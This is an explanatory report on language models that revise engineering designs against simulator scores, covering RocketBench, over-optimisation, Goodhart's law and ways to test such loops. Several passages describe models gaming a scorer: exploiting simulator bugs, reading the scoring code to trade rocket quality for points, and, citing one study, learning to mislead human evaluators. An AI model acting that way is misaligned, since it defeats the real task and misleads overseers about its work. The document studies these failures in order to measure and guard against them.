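# Evaluating language-model reasoning by simulator feedback: what score-driven self-correction optimises, how it overfits, and how to test and report it

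## Background: how a language model revises its work against a simulator's score

In score-driven revision, a language model, which is a neural network that generates text, works on a problem whose solutions a computer can grade. The model proposes a design, a plan or a program, an automatic scorer gives the proposal a number, and the model writes a new version after seeing that number. The cycle repeats, sometimes for dozens of rounds, without a person judging the attempts. The scorer usually contains a simulator, a program that computes how the proposed object or system would behave under a model of the physics.

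Engineers already use the method on real design problems. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026), a model chooses and sizes a building's energy equipment. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), a model reshapes a magnesium stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open. Other groups have worked on trusses, airfoils, electric motors and car bodies.

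The target property is what such a team wants, for instance a rocket that flies as intended. The score only approximates this property, so it can rise without the property improving. A rising score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from the number of attempts.

### The parts of the loop

Take an amateur rocket that should climb to 3,000 metres and come down gently. The language model is the proposer: from a description of the task it writes a file with the rocket's dimensions, motor and parachute. A flight simulator computes the trajectory, and a scoring formula turns the trajectory into one number, say

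score = −|h − 3000| − 100 · max(0, v − 5)

where h is the peak height in metres and v the landing speed in metres per second. A rocket that reaches 2,950 metres and lands at 6 metres per second scores −50 − 100 = −150; a perfect flight scores 0. Simulator and formula together make up the scorer. Even this short formula contains decisions that the team may not have thought hard about. One metre per second of excess landing speed costs as much as 100 metres of height, and the strength of the fins does not count at all. A proposal that scores well because of such a gap, or because of an error in the simulator, is an exploit.

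After each run, the model receives feedback as text, which may be only the score or a long report. In the stent study, it includes the strain in every named bend of the part. The model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its output, do not change between attempts, so the model can use earlier attempts only if the text it reads includes a record of them. This record is often the conversation so far, and sometimes a set of files.

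A selection rule then settles which proposal goes forward. Under keep-best selection the loop reports, or continues from, the highest-scoring proposal so far. The energy study enforces this with a script that restores the previous configuration whenever a new one fails to lower the cost. Last comes the stopping rule: a score that counts as good enough, or a simulator-call budget, the number of times a method may run the simulator. In outline:

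```
best ← none;  memory ← empty;  calls ← 0
repeat
    proposal ← model(task, memory)               # proposer
    output   ← simulate(proposal)                # simulator
    calls    ← calls + 1
    score    ← formula(output)                   # scoring formula
    feedback ← describe(output, score)           # feedback text
    add (proposal, feedback) to memory           # memory of past attempts
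    if best is none or score > best.score:
        best ← (proposal, score)                 # selection rule
until score ≥ goal or calls = budget             # stopping rule
return best
```

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write the revision step as a random draw:

yₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, yₜ, vₜ, hₜ)

Here x is the task, yₜ the current draft, vₜ the checker's report on it, hₜ the retained history, and π the probability distribution over new drafts that the model defines. Their loop ends at the first draft that passes every check, or after eight revisions. The score can influence the next draft only through the text in vₜ and hₜ. A gradient-based optimiser computes the direction in which the score improves, whereas a language model has to infer one from that text and what it already knows about rockets or stents.

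### Three uses of a score

In the loop above, the model reads the score as feedback before its next attempt, and the selection rule uses the score to pick among attempts. Selection also works without feedback. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n independent proposals without seeing any scores, and a script keeps the highest-scoring one. Because the highest of many scores tends to beat a single score, the reported score goes up even though the model hasn't revised any of its proposals.

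The remaining use of the scores is training, in which an algorithm uses them to change the model's weights, so the effect persists on later problems. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, divides the field similarly: rewards used during training, rewards that guide or rank outputs at inference (when the finished model is in use), and rewards that guide correction after an output exists. This report covers feedback and selection, and discusses training only where a study combines it with one of them.

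Feedback and selection can each raise a score, so a comparison between two methods is fair only if both get the same number of simulator calls. The comparison also needs a no-model baseline, which is a fixed answer, a simple rule or a classical optimiser applied to the same task.

### Why researchers wanted an external scorer

A simpler method omits the scorer and asks the model to review its own answer and try again. Several 2023 papers reported large gains from this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called revision without external feedback "intrinsic self-correction" and examined where the earlier gains had come from. They found that in experiments with two prominent methods, RCI and Reflexion, a script had compared each attempt with the correct answer and ended revision when the two matched.

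Stopping revision once the answer matches the label changes what the experiment measures, because revision can no longer turn a right answer into a wrong one and accuracy can only rise or stay level. The rule helps even more on multiple-choice questions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that an agent that never repeats an answer solves any question with n options after at most n − 1 rejections.

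Huang and colleagues tested both versions on two models, with up to two rounds of revision. They used GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised, label decides when to stop (%) | Revised twice, no label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
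| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in the middle column becomes a loss when the label is removed. The GPT-4 rows use 200 questions each, and both HotpotQA rows use only 100, so a drop of a point or two there means little by itself. The contrast between the columns is much stronger evidence. The paper suggests, plausibly, that GPT-3.5's score collapses on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options look relevant to the question, and a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them.

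Revision can also appear to help because the first prompt was weak. On a task of writing text that contains specified words, revision with the prompts from the Self-Refine method raised accuracy from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback step into the first prompt, the first answers reached 81.8 per cent, and revision lowered accuracy to 75.1 per cent.

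In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this criticism to the wider literature. They label experiments "unrealistic" if they rely on correct answers, and "unfair" if they give the revision step an instruction or tool that the first attempt lacked. Excluding both kinds, they found no major work in which a prompted model reliably corrected itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as lists in which the model can verify each item separately. Revision did work with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing good feedback, since models could generally act on it once they had it.

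Experiments by Stechly and colleagues support the same conclusion. They had GPT-4 solve puzzles and planning problems, with either GPT-4 itself or an exact checking program as the critic. With GPT-4 as critic, performance fell in almost all the domains, largely because it rejected many of its own valid solutions. Performance rose substantially with the checking program. These results give a practical reason to use an external scorer, provided its scores are correct.

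Training can also teach a model to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked to revise its answers on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent. The researchers then trained the model with rewards from an answer checker. Ordinary training of this kind failed because the model learnt to give its best answer first and not change it. Their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus proportional to the second attempt's reward minus the first's, which rewards the model for fixing a wrong answer and penalises it for spoiling a correct one. After this training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent on 500 problems kept out of training, with no checker available during the test. Most of the change came from spoiling fewer correct answers.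 The share of problems on which revision did so fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent.

### Self-correction in newer models

Most of those results concern models from 2023 and 2024. Later measurements are more mixed, and a small piece of arithmetic explains a good part of the mixture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

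Δ = (1 − A) · R − A · H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K had A = 17.4 per cent, R = 35.0 and H = 19.1, which gives a gain of 25.5 points even though revision spoiled nearly a fifth of the correct answers. Suppose a model with the same R and H started from 90 per cent. It would lose almost 14 points. The break-even point is A = R / (R + H), here about 65 per cent, so a more accurate model needs a much lower rate of damage before a second look pays.

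Across three tests and 29 models with public weights, Zhang found that unconditional revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Accuracy fell most often on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Some of the figures need careful interpretation; for one reasoning model, for example, about half of the first attempts on GSM8K hit a length limit before the reasoning finished.

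The formula also fits the materials science results in *MatSciBench* (2025). Across five models, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and it did the most harm on easy questions, where more answers were correct to begin with. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which a DeepSeek model with 94 per cent accuracy corrected 16.7 per cent of its own errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent. This is thin evidence that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, because a model that is nearly always right leaves few errors to count, and those may well be the harder ones.

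How easily the model can check an answer seems to matter more. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that revision improved results on every benchmark when they pooled their models. It helped most on SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a proposed solution is easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's SAT score from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent without making any correct answer wrong. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model's score fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose by about one point.

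Results on open-ended work are less encouraging. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from eleven fields, and a separate language model graded each answer against a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3 per cent and gained only 1.8 points over five turns without feedback. When told which checklist items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 per cent by the fifth turn. This second result somewhat overstates the value of feedback, because the hints came from the same checklist used for grading.

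Better revision procedures help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a net gain without an outside check when the model writes its reasoning as separate steps, but its larger gains of 20 to 40 per cent required a perfect verifier. None of these studies tested the newest frontier models, such as the GPT-6 Astra that redesigned the stent, and the gap between checked and unchecked revision may be narrower for them.

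A correct external report does not guarantee success either. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models complete and exact reports on texts that had to meet requirements such as a precise word count. The average success rate after at most eight revisions ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failing models often returned to a draft they had already submitted. The reports listed the unmet requirements and, for length, how many words to add or remove, which is more information than most simulators can give a designer.

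### Scorers that decide and scorers that approximate

Some scorers directly check the property that users want, so if the problem is stated correctly, a model that raises its score has done what its users wanted. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a pass means that the proof is valid. Stechly and colleagues used checkers of the same kind. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, a program evaluates the expression. In graph colouring, a program checks that no two linked points share a colour.

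*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), which argues for pairing language models with sound external verifiers, notes that an external simulator sometimes serves as the verifier. A physics simulator can do this only in part, because it computes what would happen in its own simplified world and so can't guarantee that an answer is correct.

A simulator's fidelity is how closely its simulated world matches the real one in the region where the team uses it. A flight simulator whose drag formula comes from slow flights may predict a slow rocket's height to within a few metres but be badly wrong for a rocket that breaks the sound barrier. High-fidelity simulations take longer to run. The stent team optimised on a reduced model that takes about two hours per run and checked one improved design in a fuller model that takes 17 to 39 hours.

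Many simulators also use randomness. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random draws, and the same seed always produces the same draws. If the rocket simulator adds gusts of wind, seed 7 might produce a gust from the west two seconds after every launch. A design with slightly lopsided fins could score very well under seed 7 but drift off course under seed 8.

Held-out instances are test cases that played no part in proposing, revising or selecting designs. Suppose the team scores every design on ten recorded wind profiles and holds back five others until the loop has ended. The final rocket misses its target height by 20 metres on the ten profiles and by 400 metres on the five. The loop has overfitted to the scorer, meaning its gains depended on particular test cases, seeds or settings and shrank when these changed.

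## What the loop optimises

RocketBench, a benchmark from *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025), closely resembles the rocket example above. In it, language models design rockets for a score out of 100. Simonds published the scoring formula, which favours some designs that no rocketry team would want to fly.

### The RocketBench tasks

The first task follows a category of the Spaceport America Cup, a student competition, where the target height is 10,000 feet (3,048 metres) and the rocket must land safely. The model picks one of seven commercial motors. It also chooses the dimensions and materials of the body, nose cone, fins and tail, the size of the parachutes and the angle of the launch rail. In the second task, the rocket must land at a point about 5.7 kilometres from the launch site.

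The simulator is RocketPy, a program that computes a rocket's position and rotation through powered flight and parachute descent. Simonds cites comparisons with real flights in which RocketPy predicted the peak height to within 2 per cent. For the benchmark, Simonds added a price list, a stress calculation that determines whether the rocket breaks up, and checks that reject impossible designs, such as a body narrower than its motor.

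After each attempt, the model receives its earlier designs, the reasoning it wrote for them and their results. For the altitude task, Simonds lists these results as the peak height, the cost and whether the structure held. For the landing task, the landing position replaces the peak height. If the list is complete, a model on the altitude task was never given its rocket's drift or landing speed, although these account for 25 of the 100 points.

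The prompt also contains the code that computes the score, so a model can calculate how many points a cheaper motor will add without first trying one.

### Trade-offs in the formula

With h for the peak height in metres, x for the horizontal drift in metres, c for the cost in dollars and v for the landing speed in metres per second, the altitude task's score is

```
score = 50 · max(0, 1 − |h − 3048| / 3048)      altitude accuracy
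      + 10 · (1 if the structure holds, else 0)  structural integrity
      + 10 · max(0, 1 − x / 914)                 drift
      + 15 · max(0, 1 − c / 1000)                cost
      + 15 · max(0, 1 − v / 25)                  landing speed
```

Because the formula adds its terms together, a gain on one can always make up for a loss on another. A design loses half a point for each 1 per cent of altitude error, about 30 metres, and half a point for each extra $33. Suppose a $600 design misses the target height by 2 per cent, or 61 metres. All else equal, a $400 version gains 3 points on cost. If its altitude error grows to 7 per cent, or 213 metres, it loses 2.5 points and still scores half a point higher than the original.

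The score also lets a low cost make up for structural failure. A rocket that holds together and costs $900 earns 11.5 points for structure and cost combined (10 + 1.5). One that breaks up in flight but costs $200 earns 12 (0 + 12), so it scores higher if everything else is equal. A team that considers structural failure unacceptable could instead give every design that breaks a total score of zero.

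The prompt's instructions specify a landing below 5 metres per second, but its code has no threshold at that speed. A rocket that lands at 5 metres per second earns 12 of the 15 points, and one that lands at 10 earns 9. The 3-point difference equals the penalty for spending another $200. Above 25 metres per second the term is zero, and a hard landing scores the same as a crash.

The formula also gives many points to rockets that barely fly. A rocket with the cheapest motor, at $65, that rises a few metres and lands gently beside the launch rail gets nearly 49 points before deducting the cost of its materials, if the simulator completes the run. Almost none of those points are for altitude. A RocketBench score of 49 is therefore closer to the bottom of the useful range than to the middle.

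For the landing task, Simonds's text gives weights of 75 per cent for landing accuracy, 15 for structural integrity, 5 for cost and 5 for landing speed. The printed equation uses 0.05 for structural integrity, so its weights sum to 0.90 and no design could score above 90. Simonds reports scores of 91.6 and 95.6, which suggests that the benchmark used the weights in the text. The difference affects which designs win, because a structural failure lowers the score as much as landing 1,130 metres further from the target if the weight is 15, but 380 metres further if it is 5.

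Simonds chose the weights by judgement to approximate how competitions score rockets, and they are defensible. But any weighted sum lets a gain on one term offset a loss on another, and a loop that maximises the sum will accept every such trade-off that raises the total, even by a fraction of a point.

### What the models and the expert scored

Simonds gave the same tasks to four language models and to one person with several years' experience in university rocketry competitions. The results are from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

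| Designer | Altitude task, first attempt | Altitude task, after up to ten attempts | Landing task, highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 63.04 | 74.79 | about 69 |
| o1 | 64.37 | 68–69 | 71.78 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 52.14 | 66.71 | 40–45 |
| GPT-4o | 43–57 throughout | no clear trend | below 23 |
| Human expert | 44.27 | 76.57 | 91.60 |

On the altitude task, three of the models started well ahead of the expert, who overtook all of them by the fifth attempt. When Simonds then gave two of the models 30 attempts, Claude 3.7 levelled off at about 75.73 and o1 at 67.7. On the landing task, the expert started at 46 and passed 90 by the fifth attempt, while the models' scores rose and fell from one attempt to the next. Simonds also compared revision with best-of-ten sampling, which a later section examines.

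Simonds then trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote designs in batches of 64, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring designs more likely. On the altitude task, the average score in a batch rose from 19 to 76 over 50 training steps, and the best design scored 79.98. On the landing task, the average rose from 2 to about 94 over 84 steps, and the best design scored 95.6. One of the trained model's designs landed within 12 metres of the target.

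*LLMs for Engineering* presents this as performance beyond human experts, but the expert made ten attempts, while the trained model needed about 3,000 simulations to pass the expert's scores. The best score from thousands of designs also overstates the model's typical performance, so the batch averages, which include the failures, are better evidence. On the landing task, the trained model's average design scored higher than the expert's best, and on the altitude task the two were nearly equal. Training taught the model to write designs that this formula and this simulator rate highly. Whether those designs would make better rockets than the expert's depends on how closely the score matches what a team wants.

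### Why the best score overstates the best design

Take best-of-n sampling, and write each design's score as

S = T + E

where T is the target property, expressed in points, and E is the error. The error covers both the simulator's mistakes and the gaps in the formula. A design can reach the top of the list because T is high or because E happens to be high, and the winner usually has some of each.

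Suppose T and E are independent and normally distributed across designs, T with a standard deviation of 4 points and E with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points, above the mean score. The highest of a hundred is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above it.

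The next step is to divide this excess between T and E. For independent normal variables, the expected value of T given the score is

E[T | S = s] = mean of T + (s − mean of S) · 4² / (4² + 3²)

The fraction equals 0.64, so on average 64 per cent of the winner's lead is real and 36 per cent is error.

| Designs drawn | Winner's score above the mean | Real part | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
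| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 |

In this model, the highest-scoring of a hundred designs is actually better than the highest-scoring of ten, by about 3 points on average. But its score overstates the improvement, showing 12.5 points when the true figure is 8.

The 64 per cent depends on how much the designs differ in quality. If the model's designs are nearly all equally good, so that T has a standard deviation of only 1 point while E keeps its 3, the real share falls to 10 per cent. The best of a hundred designs would then score 7.9 points above the mean, but only 0.8 of those points would be real. Surviving candidates tend to resemble each other late in an optimisation, so small gains are least trustworthy at that stage.

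### Errors that a rerun cannot reveal

If the error comes from random gusts of wind, the team can easily detect it by rerunning the winning design with new random seeds. In the ten-design example, the winner's score would drop from 7.7 points above the mean to about 4.9 when averaged over many reruns.

A deterministic simulator returns the same result every time for the same inputs. If its equations underestimate the drag on a certain fin shape, it will overestimate how high a rocket with those fins flies, and rerunning it will give the same wrong height. Finding the mistake takes information from outside the simulator, such as a more detailed simulation, a wind-tunnel test or an actual flight.

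An undetected error can harm the choice of design only if it differs between designs, because an error that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. In RocketBench, a 2 per cent error in the simulated height can change a design's score by about one point. Claude 3.7's plateau after 30 attempts was 0.84 points below the expert's best, so the simulator may not be accurate enough to show which of the two would have flown closer to the target height.

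The normal distribution also understates the problem, because under it very large errors almost never happen, whereas exploits can produce errors of that size in a few designs. Suppose that one design in a hundred triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score, and that these designs are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. The chance of drawing at least one is 10 per cent in ten draws and 63 per cent in a hundred, and whenever any are drawn, one of them wins. Running ten times as many simulations, from ten draws to a hundred, then raises the winner's expected score from about 12 to about 37 points above the ordinary mean, but the team gets a worse rocket on average, because the real improvement falls from 4.5 to 3.5 points.

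### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take these estimates at face value should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

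The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best option then tends to win on merit. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that it shrinks more slowly than their original paper indicated, because a mistake in their simulation had made the figures too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time but still overestimates its value, with an expected disappointment of 0.21, not 0.05.

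Simonds's RocketBench charts of scores over successive attempts show the best of three runs for each language model but a single run for the expert. If runs vary roughly normally, taking the best of three again raises a model's result by about 0.85 of the standard deviation between runs. The expert still finished ahead, so the expert's lead was probably a little larger than the charts show.

The standard remedy is to shrink the winning estimate towards the average, as the factor of 0.64 does in the example above. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes two papers, one by its author and one by Smith and Winkler, that use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the whole set of options. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a newer version of this method removed more bias than existing methods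 in tests at Meta.

Shrinkage is harder to apply to a simulator loop than this suggests. From the scores alone, a team can calculate their overall standard deviation of 5, but not the standard deviations of 4 for the designs and 3 for the error. With a deterministic simulator, the team can estimate those two only by measuring the target property of some designs in another way.

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had grouped under this name.

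The regressional variant is the selection effect derived above. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus normal noise, and note that no imperfect measure can avoid the effect. In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches designs for which the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a drag formula that works for ordinary rockets may fail for the extremely thin one the loop produces. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about optimising agents, regards the regressional variant as the easiest to handle, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects it, and the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

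The causal variant occurs when someone changes a measure that only correlated with the goal. Suppose that in past competitions the rockets that landed slowly also tended to survive for another flight, largely because careful teams built them. A loop that fits a bigger parachute to a flimsy rocket lowers the landing speed without making the rocket any better built. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own aims, such as a contractor whose pay depends on the measure. A language model that reads the scoring code and searches it for weaknesses would come close to this case.

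### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of prolonged optimisation against an imperfect scorer. Their scorers were reward models, neural networks trained on examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" models on these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

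They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance between the model's original distribution of answers and the distribution after optimisation. The distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

d = √KL, with KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ten samples give d = 1.2, a hundred give 1.9, and 60,000 give only 3.2. Measured from the unoptimised model, the gold score R followed these curves:

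best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses as optimisation continues. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score is 0.83 at ten samples, peaks at 1.0 at about 150, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000.

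Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still fit the data. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold scores. They compared only two sizes of the model that wrote the answers, and the larger one started with better answers but showed about the same amount of over-optimisation.

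Gao and colleagues derive the same split between real gain and noise as in the rocket example, and point out that with independent normal errors the gold score can never go down. In their experiments it did fall after the peak, so such errors can't be the full explanation. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation will eventually produce answers that are far too long.

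Later work extended the result in several directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in the role of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

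√(min(ln M, K))

where K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. Once K passes roughly ln M, the data can't support any further real gain. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, and for their smallest proxy the peak gold scores fitted √(ln M) very closely (R² = 0.992). The simpler ln M did almost as well (0.990), so the data don't settle the exact form. They do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Each further improvement in the peak takes many times more data than the last.

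The harm from selecting on a score also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation as the rocket example, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. When goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly as selection narrows. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit, that correlation can turn negative. For such errors, the paper suggests a rough limit of selecting no more narrowly than the top 14 per cent, or about the best of seven, even if score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99.

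Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for a rule that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. If the score's errors have a heavy enough tail compared with the target property, then as the threshold rises, the accepted options eventually become no better on average than unselected ones. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and the target property has no upper limit, raising the threshold improves the accepted options without limit. Both theorems assume the errors are independent of the target property, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to drop this assumption.

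The rewards from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. A physics simulator could easily be different, because its equations may be accurate for almost every design but badly wrong for the few that trigger a bug or fall outside the range of its data. This pattern produces rare, very large errors. Kwa and colleagues observe that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and RocketBench's score is capped at 100. That cap is still too high to help much, since a bug that gave full marks for altitude could be worth up to 50 points, more than the difference between the expert's first and best attempts.

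### How revision differs from independent draws

Most of the calculations above are for designs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In score-driven revision, each draft depends on earlier ones, so the distribution changes with each revision. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as an important case of this, because each generation descends from those selected in the previous one.

Suppose each revision randomly changes the current design, moving the target property with a standard deviation of 1 point and the error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, each a quarter of the spread used before. Under keep-best selection, each round then adds 0.5 points on average.

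| Method | Score gain after 10 simulations | Real part | Score gain after 100 simulations | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, keep the best | 7.7 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Small random revisions, keep the best | 5.0 | 3.2 | 49.9 | 31.9 |

Independent draws do better at first because one lucky draft can be far above average. Revision overtakes them later because its gains accumulate. Its error accumulates too, reaching 18 points after a hundred rounds, compared with 4.5 for independent draws. A real design would stop improving long before it gained 50 points, as Claude 3.7's plateau on the altitude task suggests, so the table exaggerates the advantage of revision over long runs.

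Revision also carries errors from one draft to the next. If the fourth draft scores well because the simulator underestimates the drag on its fins, the fifth draft will probably have much the same fins. Independent draws would repeat the mistake only by chance. A long run of drafts with steadily improving scores is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since one early error may have raised all of their scores.

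Gao and colleagues saw a similar difference between their two methods. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the original model, and its KL divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold score but eventually reached a higher gold score. They did not test a model that revises its answers with fixed weights, so their paper gives no measured over-optimisation curve for the kind of loop in RocketBench.

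The calculation also assumes that revisions are random, but a language model's revisions are not, because it reads the feedback and, in RocketBench, the scoring code. If the model thickens the fins after feedback that the rocket broke up, nearly all of the gain in score may be real. But the model could also switch to a cheaper motor after calculating that this adds 3 points and loses only 2.5 for altitude. The score then rises while the rocket flies further from its target. The 64 per cent doesn't apply to either revision, and the score alone can't show which one the model made.

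## What a simulator sees and what a human judge sees

A team may want a person, or a second language model acting as judge, to review a high-scoring design. Either can catch mistakes that a simulator misses, and vice versa.

### A footbridge with a floating roof

Suppose a self-correction loop designs a small covered footbridge. The simulator treats the deck as a beam and computes how much it vibrates when people walk across. The scoring formula adds 10 points for each metre of deck under the roof, subtracts 1 point for every 10 kilograms of steel, and subtracts more points for vibration.

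The posts that hold up the roof weigh 300 kilograms. The simulator models only the deck, and the formula calculates the covered length from the roof's outline, so a revision that deletes the posts gains 30 points. The scorer accepts this design, but anyone who glances at a drawing will reject it because nothing supports the roof.

Now put the posts back, so that the drawing looks fine. The deck is 20 centimetres deep and has a natural frequency of 2.0 hertz, which means that it bounces twice a second after someone jumps on it. People also take about two steps a second. In a simple vibrating structure, a rhythmic push causes more movement than a steady push of the same strength, by a factor of

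1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where r is the walking rate divided by the natural frequency, and ζ measures how quickly vibrations die away. With r = 1 and ζ = 0.01, the factor is 50. If the deck carries little besides its own weight, making it 24 centimetres deep raises the natural frequency to 2.4 hertz, and the factor drops to about 3. Hardly anyone could tell from a drawing that 4 centimetres matter this much, but the simulator reports it on the first run. A bridge engineer might suspect the thinner deck, but would have to calculate the frequency to be sure.

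A language model would probably notice the floating roof more easily in a picture than in a list of coordinates. In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) gave their models pictures of each structure from six directions, with nearer parts in darker colours to show depth.

### Cost, consistency and blind spots

The table below compares simulators, people and language models as judges. The longest simulator time comes from the stent study. The figures for people come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which paid evaluators checked a model's answers and programs. The language-model figures come from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on commercial systems that rewrite their own instructions.

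| | Simulator and formula | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Physical quantities in a simulated world | Whether the design suits its purpose, as far as the person can tell | How well a text, file or picture fits written criteria |
| Cost per judgement | From a fraction of a second to 39 hours | $1 to $9, for up to 3 or 10 minutes' work | About 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to review one change |
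| Consistency | Identical on every run, unless it uses random draws | Correlation of 0.63 between people who checked programs | Reruns usually changed at most one result per test set |
| What sways it | Any feature that changes the computed result, including one that triggers a bug | Confident arguments, invented evidence, time pressure | Tidy style, favoured vocabulary, earlier conversation |
| What it misses | Requirements outside the formula, errors in its own physics | Effects that need calculation, subtle faults | Effects that appear only when the design runs |

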